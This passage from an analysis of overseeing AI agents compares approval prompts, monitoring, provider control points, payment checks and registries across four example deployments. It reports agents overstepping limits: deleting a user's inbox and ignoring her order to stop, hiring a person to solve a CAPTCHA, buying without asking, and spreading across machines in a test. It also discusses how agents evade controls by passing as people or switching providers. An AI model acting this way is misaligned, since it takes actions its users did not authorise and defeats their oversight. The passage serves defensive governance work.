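| C: purchasing agent (1, 2, 0) | Before non-refundable, recurring or credit purchases | Agent's log, matched with the card statement | The bank's payment alerts | A sample of orders each quarter | Nobody outside the agent enforces the cap |
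| D: trading agent (at least 2, 4, 2) | Nobody to ask | The public ledger | Anyone can watch the wallet | Not possible without the operator | It asks for an account and no verified operator comes forward |

D's last entry is for an exchange, host or seller that D wants to use, because D has no employer to refuse it.

The company can also approve an agent in stages. IMDA describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first only its own employees could use them, on less sensitive systems and without MCP servers. GovTech set up central logging and a route to approved servers before it began extending access to other agencies.

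Live monitoring needs a response for each kind of alert. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review and, for serious ones, halting the agent until a person has reviewed the alert. It also advises denying an action by default when the approver can't be reached. For B, that means a 3 a.m. request to delete live data waits until morning, even if the deletion would restore the service.

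### Does human approval work?

An approval step has to be part of the software, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

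Even when the software pauses for approval, people usually give it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

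Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six commands that auto mode had allowed, so adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

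Anthropic published these results when announcing that it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so an engineer reviewing a command for their company's live database would probably take more care. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is reasonable if such requests are rare enough for someone to read them.

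Experience seems to make people approve fewer actions individually and monitor the agent more. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarises Anthropic's earlier usage study, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but B can delete a database before anyone can interrupt it.

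Yan's own experiment had no company behind it. Each of 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Who decides | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
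|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | About 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The model in the second row referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Better detection would not have helped, because the harm got through when participants approved the actions.

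Rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who reviewed every action individually approved only 40% of the overreaching ones. Part of the gap could arise because the most cautious participants had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. That cannot explain much of the gap for purchases, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask" and 61% of those 31 approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of the people who reviewed every action.

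Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the difference between that group and the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction. The study did not involve anyone's real money or messages.

Yan's participants still caught far more than Anthropic's testers. The participants read plain descriptions of each action, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had reason to keep looking. Bad requests are much rarer in ordinary use, so I expect a catch rate closer to the 13.6% for a busy coding agent.

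### Asking less often and showing more

Staged approval is meant to save people's attention for the decisions that need it. The user approves a plan, the agent carries out the routine steps, and the software asks again before anything serious. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reading a file needs no approval, approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval to run a shell command can be permanent for the project.

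Some evidence suggests that people read plans. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual actions. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether they would spot a dangerous one. A plan also cannot show what a hostile web page will later add to the task. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 saved time but did not raise the share of overreach that people blocked.

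Approval prompts also often leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. A permanent approval would also cover any later changes to the script.

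CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands, such as a note that a database backup will not change the original. These explanations help, but they can be wrong. They should also cover earlier steps, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. If B asks to post a bug report on a public site, the engineer needs to see that B has just read customer records.

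Refusing one action should also be separate from refusing a whole approach, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends. Otherwise, an engineer who blocks B's command to delete a table may find that B has written a script to delete it.

IMDA suggests checking whether approval still works by tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate could mean that the approver is careless or that the agent is good. A company can find out which by occasionally planting a request that looks dangerous but does nothing, as in Anthropic's test, and counting how many people approve it.

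### Where the next hour does most good

The deployment with the worst rating isn't necessarily where the next hour of work will prevent the most harm. A simple way to compare tasks is

saving per hour = expected loss × share of the loss avoided / hours of work.

The figures below are invented, apart from D's loss, which is the result of the loss formula used for rating.

| Task | Expected loss | Share avoided | Hours | Saving per hour |
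|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review one agent like A | $5 | 20% | 1 | $1 |
| Review one agent like B | $4,000 | 50% | 5 | $400 |
| Review one agent like C | $100 | 50% | 1 | $50 |
| Trace one agent like D | $57,600 | 25%, the chance of success | 100 | $144 |
| Introduce one measure at a provider that 20 agents like D use | $1,152,000 | 30% | 200 | $1,728 |

An agent like D causes by far the largest loss, but tracing it saves little more than a third as much per hour as reviewing an agent like B. The estimate of 144 dollars an hour for D is generous because it is calculated as if finding the operator prevents the entire loss. Work on agents like D saves the most per hour when one measure, such as an identity check at a shared host, affects many of them at once.

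The provider measure saves nothing until it is finished. Someone with only 40 hours this quarter cannot finish it alone and would do better to review eight agents like B, saving $16,000. Someone with 200 hours could finish the provider measure and save $345,600, compared with $80,000 from reviewing forty agents like B.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Most of D's victims have no connection to any particular company, so a company that counts only its own losses will start with B. A regulator should count everyone's losses, and it is better placed than a company to persuade a provider to act.

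Several plausible changes to the estimates would alter the order:

- If many of the 20 agents simply moved to another provider, the measure might cut losses by 5% instead of 30%. It would then save 288 dollars an hour, less than reviewing B.
- If investigators could trace 70% of agents like D, tracing would save 403 dollars an hour and narrowly overtake reviewing B.
- If a review of B only added an approval prompt, and engineers caught dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, it would save 544 dollars in five hours. That is about 109 dollars an hour, less than tracing D.
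- Repeated reviews of the same agent usually find less. If each review halves the loss that remains, the second review of B saves 200 dollars an hour and the third only 100.

A better estimate is worth the time only if it could change the order. Finding out whether A's expected loss is 5 dollars or 15 would not change the order, but a few calls to find out how easily D's hosting could move elsewhere might redirect 200 hours of work.

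This method is less reliable for catastrophic harm, because the ranking can depend on the chance of a rare event, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of two. Suppose B also has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of destroying records worth 20 million dollars, as in the earlier rating example. That adds 10,000 dollars to its expected loss. If the review halves that loss too, it saves 1,400 dollars an hour, still less than the provider measure saves. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the review would save 2,400 dollars an hour and come first.

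An average also doesn't reflect how much worse a loss is if it bankrupts the company. Before ranking anything by savings per hour, the assessor should look for harms the organisation could not survive and remove them where possible. For B, that could mean keeping one backup that none of its credentials can reach, which may take an afternoon and doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

A few hours should also go to randomly chosen agents with low ratings, because those ratings may be wrong. If A has somehow acquired B's credentials, a ranking based on A's rating won't reveal it, and reviewing A will still appear to save only a dollar an hour.

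### How Singapore sets priorities

Official rules also direct attention to some deployments before others. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to the MDDI ministry press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

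The framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on the field of use, access to sensitive data and outside systems, the scope of the agent's actions and whether anyone can reverse them. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. Version 1.5 added the complexity of the whole system and reliance on an outside supplier's agent.

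These factors would put B well ahead of A, which seems right. They have no scores or thresholds, so each organisation has to decide how much each factor matters.

IMDA does not list spending authority as a separate factor, so an organisation could consider every factor and still give the same rating to C, with its 500-dollar card, and to an agent that can empty the company's main account. IMDA does use financial transactions as an example of high impact, lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, and suggests that users set an amount above which the agent must ask. It also describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, whose spending limit for each monthly run is enforced by secure hardware.

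The framework includes traceability only as a control, where IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to someone responsible. An exchange deciding whether to accept D as a customer would find no factor in it that covers an absent operator.

### How the EU AI Act sets priorities

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes three levels of risk for systems: unacceptable, high and minimal. Lawmakers and the Commission set these levels top-down through an abstract assessment, so an individual deployment's tools and budget have little effect on its level.

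A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls within a listed area. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these areas include employment, education, critical infrastructure, access to essential services and law enforcement. Buying office supplies and trading are not among them.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law applies to common kinds of agent. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, but one that processes invoices and triggers payments is high-risk only if it judges someone's creditworthiness. A coding agent is subject to transparency duties and may come under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into products.

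This test ranks a recruitment assistant with no budget and no ability to change anything above D. The ranking is reasonable because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and no spending cap would help someone whom the assistant wrongly rejected for a job. But an assessor who used only the Act's levels would review the recruitment assistant first and might never get to B.

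An agent's intended use depends heavily on what its provider writes about it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes this clarity, though the guidelines will not be binding, according to the May draft. A company that uses an agent sold for research to screen job applicants can become subject to the provider's obligations.

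The Act also classifies general-purpose models. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. Those duties could make every agent built on the model safer, but the designation doesn't help anyone choose which deployments of the same model to oversee first.

A system's spending limit does not change its risk level under the Act, whether the limit is 500 dollars or there is none. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight, which helps investigators reconstruct a decision, but an authority can enforce those duties only against providers and deployers it can find. The requirements for high-risk systems do not start until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

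Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. This is close to the method used here, so a company could use the same inventory to check its legal duties and to rate the deployment.

Incident reports would help correct a bad order of priorities by showing where harm occurs. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and of models with systemic risk (Article 55) to report serious incidents. The operators of B and C would usually be neither, so they could lose a database or a month's budget without having to report it under those articles. If B leaked customer records, data-protection law might still require a report. Companies can fill part of the gap by requiring staff to record every incident and near miss internally. D's operator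 is unlikely to report anything, so a regulator would have to rely on reports from victims and providers.

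## Oversight through model, hosting, service and payment providers

Deployment D, the anonymous trading agent, cannot run without other companies to supply its model, the machine it runs on, its market data and the services that take its money. Each supplier is a possible control point, meaning a place where a third party can observe, refuse or halt an agent's action. A regulator who cannot find D's operator can still ask the suppliers to act.

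Suppliers can also help when the operator is known, because the operator may refuse to stop a profitable agent or be unable to stop it. For example, if nobody at the company can revoke the coding agent's credentials (deployment B) in time, the cloud host can still shut down the agent's machine.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

The idea of overseeing agents through their providers draws heavily on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), which describes three kinds of measures.

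An agent identifier shows that an agent took an action, and sometimes which agent. For a request to a website, it could be a line in the header, the part of the request that describes the sender. Designers have to decide which actions carry an identifier and who can see it. For example, a trade might carry one that is visible to the exchange but not to other traders. The identifier can also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's model, tools, permissions and the people responsible for it. If victims report a scam, a regulator could look up the card and ask the company that serves the agent to shut it down.

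Live monitoring uses software to check an agent's actions as they happen, without needing to store them. It works best for clear rules, such as a banned tool or a spending cap. It can also compare agents to detect possible collusion that would look normal in any one agent, such as fifty agents raising prices together. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an agent that makes very large payments or starts many sub-agents until its user confirms, as banks do with suspicious transactions.

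Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so investigators can later reconstruct what happened. Some harm appears only after an agent has stopped running, so providers may have to keep the logs beyond that point. That conflicts with the privacy promises companies make to business customers. When the paper came out, Google's "no-logging" option for such customers kept logs for 72 hours. In the earlier loss example, investigators needed ten days to trace D, so a log kept for three days could be deleted before they reached the right provider.

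Chan and colleagues present all three measures as options that need more research, and do not call for immediate adoption.

The measures are easiest to apply for a company that runs an agent or its model for customers, because everything the model receives and produces already passes through the company's systems. An operator who downloads an open model and runs it elsewhere bypasses that company. The paper therefore suggests that cloud hosts could look for large deployments and ask the customer to prove that those deployments use identifiers or keep logs. It also suggests that websites and tool providers could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a company they trust.

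### What each provider can see and stop

| Control point | What it sees | What it can refuse or halt | Which agents escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text going into and out of the model, and the account that pays | One request or the whole account | Agents that run an open model or can switch provider |
| Cloud host | The customer's payment details, computing use and network connections | The machine | Agents on private, decentralised or hacked machines |
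| Website, data service or tool provider | Requests to its own service | A login, a purchase or all access | Agents that pass as people or find another service |
| Bank or card network | The payer, payee, amount and time | A payment or the whole account | Agents that earn and spend only cryptocurrency |
| Crypto exchange or stablecoin issuer | Wallet addresses and transfers; an exchange may also know its customer | A withdrawal, a conversion into ordinary money or, for some stablecoins, the tokens themselves | Agents that trade directly with other wallets in assets nobody can freeze |

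D's model provider is best placed to see D's instructions and plans. Closing D's account would stop it until it found another model. But many of the provider's lawful customers also run trading agents, and the provider can't tell from an ordinary trading request that the operator is missing. It would probably need a victim's report or a match with a planted reference code before it acted. D could avoid the provider by running an open model, but this requires larger machines, which a host would be more likely to notice.

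D's host currently has little reason to investigate D. Chan and colleagues focus on large deployments, which use a lot of computing power and may involve vast numbers of agents. In the budget used earlier, D's hosting costs 80 dollars a month, about as much as hosting a small company's website. The host will probably act only on a complaint, but it can then switch off the machine without knowing what the program does.

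A data service can refuse D's requests, but D might keep trading on yesterday's prices and lose money for itself and perhaps for others.

Stablecoin issuers and exchanges can do more. An issuer may be able to freeze D's stablecoins, but not its ether. An exchange can refuse to convert D's funds into dollars, which matters only if D, or someone collecting its profits, needs dollars.

Refusal also works only if D can't easily find a replacement. Suppose that D applies to n providers and each refuses it with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts D is

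1 − cⁿ.

If there are 20 suitable hosts and each has a 90% chance of refusing, D has an 88% chance of finding one that accepts it. With three suitable exchanges and the same refusal rate, the chance is 27%. Both chances would be lower if providers warned each other. Checks are therefore most effective where there are few suppliers, but lawful users who are wrongly refused there also have the fewest alternatives.

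The order in which providers act also matters. If the host switches off D's machine first and the only copy of the wallet's key was on it, victims may never recover the money. If the model provider closes D's account and deletes the records, investigators lose their best evidence. When there is time, it is better to save the logs and freeze any funds that can be frozen before cutting off the model and the machine. If D is doing serious harm every minute it runs, the host should switch it off at once.

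Providers will sometimes halt the wrong agent. A host that shuts down B because of a false alarm could leave a customer database half updated. Chan and colleagues suggest letting users request a human review when a provider obstructs their agent. Appeals would also help distinguish honest operators from absent ones, since a company that needs B back will identify itself within hours and D's operator probably won't.

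### What others have built since

In 2024, the emphasis was on finding out what agents were doing. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* what shared systems should exist around agents to shape what they do. They compare training a model to behave well with teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure with traffic lights and roundabouts. Infrastructure can also affect agents that were poorly trained, just as traffic lights apply to drivers who skipped their lessons.

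The paper lists nine kinds of infrastructure. Three help with attribution: linking an agent to a legal identity, certifying its properties and giving it an ID. Four shape how it interacts with others: separate channels for agent traffic, layers that let a person intervene, ways for agents to communicate and ways to enforce their commitments. The other two are incident reporting and rollbacks of an agent's actions.

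A company can benefit from a rollback system even if no one else has one. An agent ID, however, is useless until shops and banks recognise it, so the first company to adopt one pays for it and gains almost nothing. D's transfers usually can't be rolled back once the blockchain has confirmed them. The nearest substitute is to delay them, for example by having an exchange hold large withdrawals for a day. In the earlier example, D's victims needed 24 hours to notice the harm, so a two-day delay would give them some time to complain.

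Card networks have made the most visible progress on IDs. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes new services from Visa and Mastercard. These register agents and use cryptographic signatures and substitute card numbers to help distinguish legitimate agents from malicious bots. The industry calls this approach Know Your Agent. It means checking which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority, and is modelled on banks' identity checks on customers.

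Developers have also proposed ERC-8004, a standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain that record agents' identities and reputations. D could join such a registry and build an excellent reputation while its operator stayed hidden.

Governments are further behind, and no national digital identity system in force covers agents yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Estonia is testing ID codes for agents and that a draft law in Vietnam would link the electronic identity of software to its owner.

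Deployment C, the purchasing agent, would benefit from most of these systems because its operator wants shops to accept its orders. Deployment D pays by wallet, and its operator has no similar reason to enrol with a card network.

### Agents that pass as people

Websites can refuse only the agents they recognise, and an agent with a browser can leave out its identifier and click through a site as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to distinguish people from programs, but warn that these must keep working as AI improves. A service could instead demand proof of human identity before a high-risk action, but an agent might forge or steal identity documents.

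The 2024 paper's main reply is that disguise is inconvenient. An interface built for software is usually faster and more reliable than a web page built for people, so many operators will prefer it even if it requires an identifier. The separate channels in the 2025 paper could strengthen that preference. For example, a stationery shop could offer C live stock levels and instant ordering through an agent channel, and slow down unidentified programs on its ordinary site.

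This will work for C as long as the shop wants C's business. A site that blocks all agents gives honest operators a reason to disguise theirs, which makes dishonest operators' agents harder to spot. To work for D, the channel would have to offer something D could not easily get elsewhere.

### Withdrawing financial access

An agent with money can also pay people to help it get past other controls. In 2023, GPT-4 hired a person through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. Denton uses this example in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* to argue for controlling what agents can do with money. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and published the proposal in September 2025 on the Bank's staff blog, which presents staff members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

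Denton's argument rests on the structure of the payment system. A few banks, card networks and messaging services handle most payments, and they can see and block them. The law already requires them to check customers and stop illegal payments. Denton suggests building on this with a two-tier system, in which people would keep their present freedom over their money and agents would face extra rules. These could include:

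- registration of every wallet that an agent controls
- limits on the purpose, size or number of its payments
- tighter management of the software interfaces that agents use to pay
- alerts when an agent's payments look unusual
- powers, arranged in advance, to cut off agents in high-risk situations.

Withdrawing access altogether would act as a "kill switch", in Denton's words, because an agent without money can't operate at a meaningful scale in today's economy. The authorities can also raise the limits if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated, whereas nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

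Cutting off an agent's money has the advantage of being reversible, but calling it a "kill switch" overstates its effect. It limits what the agent can buy next, but someone still has to stop the program. B could still delete its company's records, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited software flaws. D could keep running on prepaid hosting for weeks after losing its wallet.

The two-tier system would also depend on knowing which wallets belong to agents. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose agent spent 31 dollars on a dozen eggs without asking first. A payment company might assume the journalist made that purchase. An operator who wants to avoid the agent rules can give the agent access to a personal account without disclosing it.

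Denton accepts that agents could move to cryptocurrency but points out that most hiring and purchasing still involves ordinary money. Regulators could therefore watch the places where people convert between the two. Denton also expects a few large exchanges and stablecoin issuers to dominate even in decentralised systems.

That reply is stronger against the person who profits from D than against D itself. If D pays its host in stablecoins, the host converts them to dollars at an exchange. The exchange sees one business depositing the combined payments of several hundred customers. It cannot single out D without the host's help, and if it refuses the host, it cuts off all the other customers too. A hidden operator who cashes out D's profits, however, has to use their own account or borrow someone else's.

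### Checks between the agent and the payment

Withdrawing access is a blunt measure. A bank could instead examine each payment an agent proposes. Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets what its user wants and prepares a payment. In the second, fixed rules decide whether the payment may go ahead. The third layer moves the money.

They separate the layers because a language model can respond differently to the same request on different days, while a payment system must apply its rules the same way every time. If C prepares an order for toner, the second layer checks the supplier, the amount and the operator's mandate. If the payment fails a check, the layer returns it to C for correction or blocks it.

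For D's wallet, the second layer checks little more than the signature and the balance, unless D's operator has chosen to add limits.

The IMF note is not meant to recommend rules, and it represents its authors' views rather than the Fund's. It also describes a legal problem that fixed rules don't solve. Most payment systems require each payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. Someone who tells an AI agent to keep the office supplied has authorised a kind of purchase, but it is unclear whether that counts as an instruction to make each payment.

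Singapore has a more practical proposal for the second layer. On 3 July 2026, its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with financial institutions and technology firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR sits between an agent and the systems it acts on, and checks the agent's identity and authority before allowing actions such as payments, trading orders, credit approvals and insurance settlements. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* adds that SAFR covers when to bring in a person and what to record for each decision.

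This resembles the policy engines that researchers have proposed for agents' tools, but a bank has the advantage of already controlling the systems that move its money. If every route to the payment system passes through the check, the bank's own agent can't avoid it by switching tools. An exchange could apply similar checks to orders from customers' agents, but D would face them only if it used such an exchange.

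### Which proposals are binding

None of these new proposals creates a legal duty. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate future rules. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry-developed framework. A Singaporean bank could therefore ignore SAFR without breaking a rule, though it must still meet its existing duties.

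Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), led a review of AI in retail financial services at the request of the regulator's board. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) makes seven recommendations for the board and executive to consider, including one to "enable the foundations for agentic finance". PwC's *FCA-commissioned review sets seven-point AI agenda for retail finance* (2026) describes these foundations as a trusted framework for agents' participation in financial services.

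A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the FCA to examine the boundary of its regulatory powers within three to six months. Two binding sets of rules stay unchanged: the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Both apply to a bank that uses an agent, but neither gives a victim of D anyone to complain about.

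HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on 14 July, is more specific about payments. It calls for a "trust framework" with three parts: rules on liability and settling disputes, Know Your Agent standards, and common technical methods for authenticating agents. Industry would develop the standards first, and the government would change the law only where appropriate.

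Independent "AI Champions" wrote the plan (Freshfields, *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, 2026), and the government accepts the recommendations addressed to it (HM Treasury, 2026). Its acceptance commits ministers to further work but does not require any bank to ask whether a customer is using an agent.

The plan also recommends collecting voluntary reports of incidents and near misses without naming the firms involved. Anonymity might encourage companies to report more openly, and the reports could show which checks catch problems. But a regulator could not use these anonymous reports to trace an agent.

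For now, the binding rules most likely to affect D are older rules against money laundering and sanctions evasion. In many countries, these rules require exchanges to identify their customers. An exchange that follows them may identify D's operator without learning that D is an agent.

### Registration and expiring credentials

A law could make registration a condition of doing business. Blycha and colleagues compare this with the rules for companies, vehicles and ships. Car registration lets the police contact the owner after a crash, though it doesn't prevent the crash.

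Like the register of A-corps, the proposed companies run by AI systems, their registry would record who answers for each agent. It would also record what that person has authorised. The process would work roughly like this:

1. The owner registers the agent when creating it. If the owner waits, the registry has no record of who authorised the agent's earlier actions.
2. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents a digital credential.
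3. That organisation's software checks the credential against the registry and compares the proposed action with the agent's authority.
4. If the credential is missing or revoked, or the action goes beyond the agent's authority, the software refuses the action or refers it to a person.

Blycha and colleagues liken the recorded authority to a "permission envelope" proposed by Avishka Wickramaratna, which sets spending limits, permitted assets and an expiry date. Expiry would be particularly useful when nobody is left to revoke the authority. Suppose credentials last 30 days and only the owner can renew them. If D were registered and its owner died, every participating exchange and host would refuse it within 30 days of the death, and after 15 days on average, even if none of them had heard about it.

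Honest operators would sometimes let a credential lapse too. C could stop ordering supplies because the responsible employee is on holiday, and a lapse could do far more harm if the agent pays a hospital's suppliers. Reminders and a second person who can renew the credential would prevent most of these failures. Credentials with shorter lifetimes would stop abandoned agents sooner but cause more accidental lapses.

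Blycha and colleagues accept that the registry reduces harm only in proportion to the share of agents that register, and that it cannot stop an agent from breaking into a device. They cite an Anthropic test in which an open model spread to all eight machines on a small network in four of five trials, although the testers had made the break-in trivial. Participating providers would refuse such a copy if it tried to buy computing power or sell its work, but a copy running on stolen machines might not need to do either.

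Registration could also exclude people who have done nothing wrong, such as hobbyists who can't afford the paperwork or people without an accepted digital identity. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who needs an agent that works in a language few approved companies support. They suggest learning from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that made secure websites more common by issuing free certificates automatically. But confirming that a real person will take responsibility for an agent is harder to automate, and probably costs more, than confirming that someone controls a web address, which is all Let's Encrypt has to do.

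Different levels of registration might lower that cost. Blycha and colleagues describe such a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives the agent an identifier. Standard registration adds details such as the agent's function and its responsible deployer, in return for legal protections. Full registration adds a bond, a sum set aside to pay claims. The bond seems especially valuable for agents like D, because victims could claim from it even if the owner disappeared.

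The EU's AI Act already has a binding register, but it covers only the providers of certain high-risk systems. Blycha and colleagues think it leaves out most agents. Their proposal is much broader but largely untested, and they say it still needs a formal threat model and empirical validation, among other things.

### Surveillance and the power of a few companies

Oversight by providers can expose users even if their agents carry no public identifier. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because one company handles everything an agent does. A handful of companies also dominate cloud computing, so searching all their customers' machines for agents would mean monitoring much of society. Governments could demand the results, or thieves could steal them.

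The 2024 paper responds by proposing limits on what each party can see. A regulator who wants to know how many agents trade shares needs only totals. Researchers looking for new kinds of failure can often use records without names. An investigator with a complaint about D may need the name on one account, and could first have to convince an independent adjudicator. Monitoring live without storing logs also leaves less data to steal.

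These limits protect users from curious officials and careless companies, but they are weaker against a government that can rewrite them.

Concentration is a separate problem. If banks and websites accept only agents from a few approved companies, those companies can raise prices or impose intrusive logging, and their customers can't easily leave. A registry could create a similar dependence. Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent of AI companies and operators, but one company, Nooriam, currently looks after the technical protocols for their proposal. They suggest an independent standards body could take over.

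Open-source identifiers would help small operators avoid the large companies. Another option in the 2024 paper is to let unidentified agents keep their access but treat operators more leniently in court if they have used identifiers and kept logs. The US takes a similar approach to health data, where an organisation's security practices can reduce its fines. This would exclude no one and give C's operator a good reason to cooperate, but it would not influence D's operator, who doesn't expect to appear in court.

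### Limiting checks to high-stakes services

Most of these drawbacks would be smaller if providers checked only where an agent could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with services such as laboratories that handle dangerous germs or chemicals, and covering business use before personal use.

An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of a narrower check. Suppose an exchange has a million accounts, and unregistered agents run 1,000 of them. Its test detects 90% of the agent-run accounts but wrongly flags 1% of those run by people. Half of the agent-run accounts are among the 20,000 that make large transfers.

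| Accounts the exchange tests | Agents found | Agents missed | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| The 20,000 with large transfers | 450 | 550 | 195 |

If the exchange tests everyone, about 92% of the accounts it flags belong to people. Under the narrower rule, that share falls to 30%, and staff can realistically review 645 cases before freezing anything. The exchange misses more than half of the agents, but most of those move smaller sums.

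The narrower rule gives operators a reason to split large transfers among several accounts. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, faces a similar problem with human traders. It collects identifying information from traders above a set size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. An exchange that sets a threshold for agents would also need to know which accounts belong together, so even a narrow check involves some loss of privacy.

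Under such a rule, deployment A, the research assistant, could read public websites without identifying its user. C's bank already knows who holds C's card. D would need a verified operator before it could move a large sum through the exchange. An operator with a good reason for secrecy could offer a credential that only a court can open. If no operator came forward, the exchange would refuse the transfer, but D could keep trading from its own wallet with anyone willing to deal with it.
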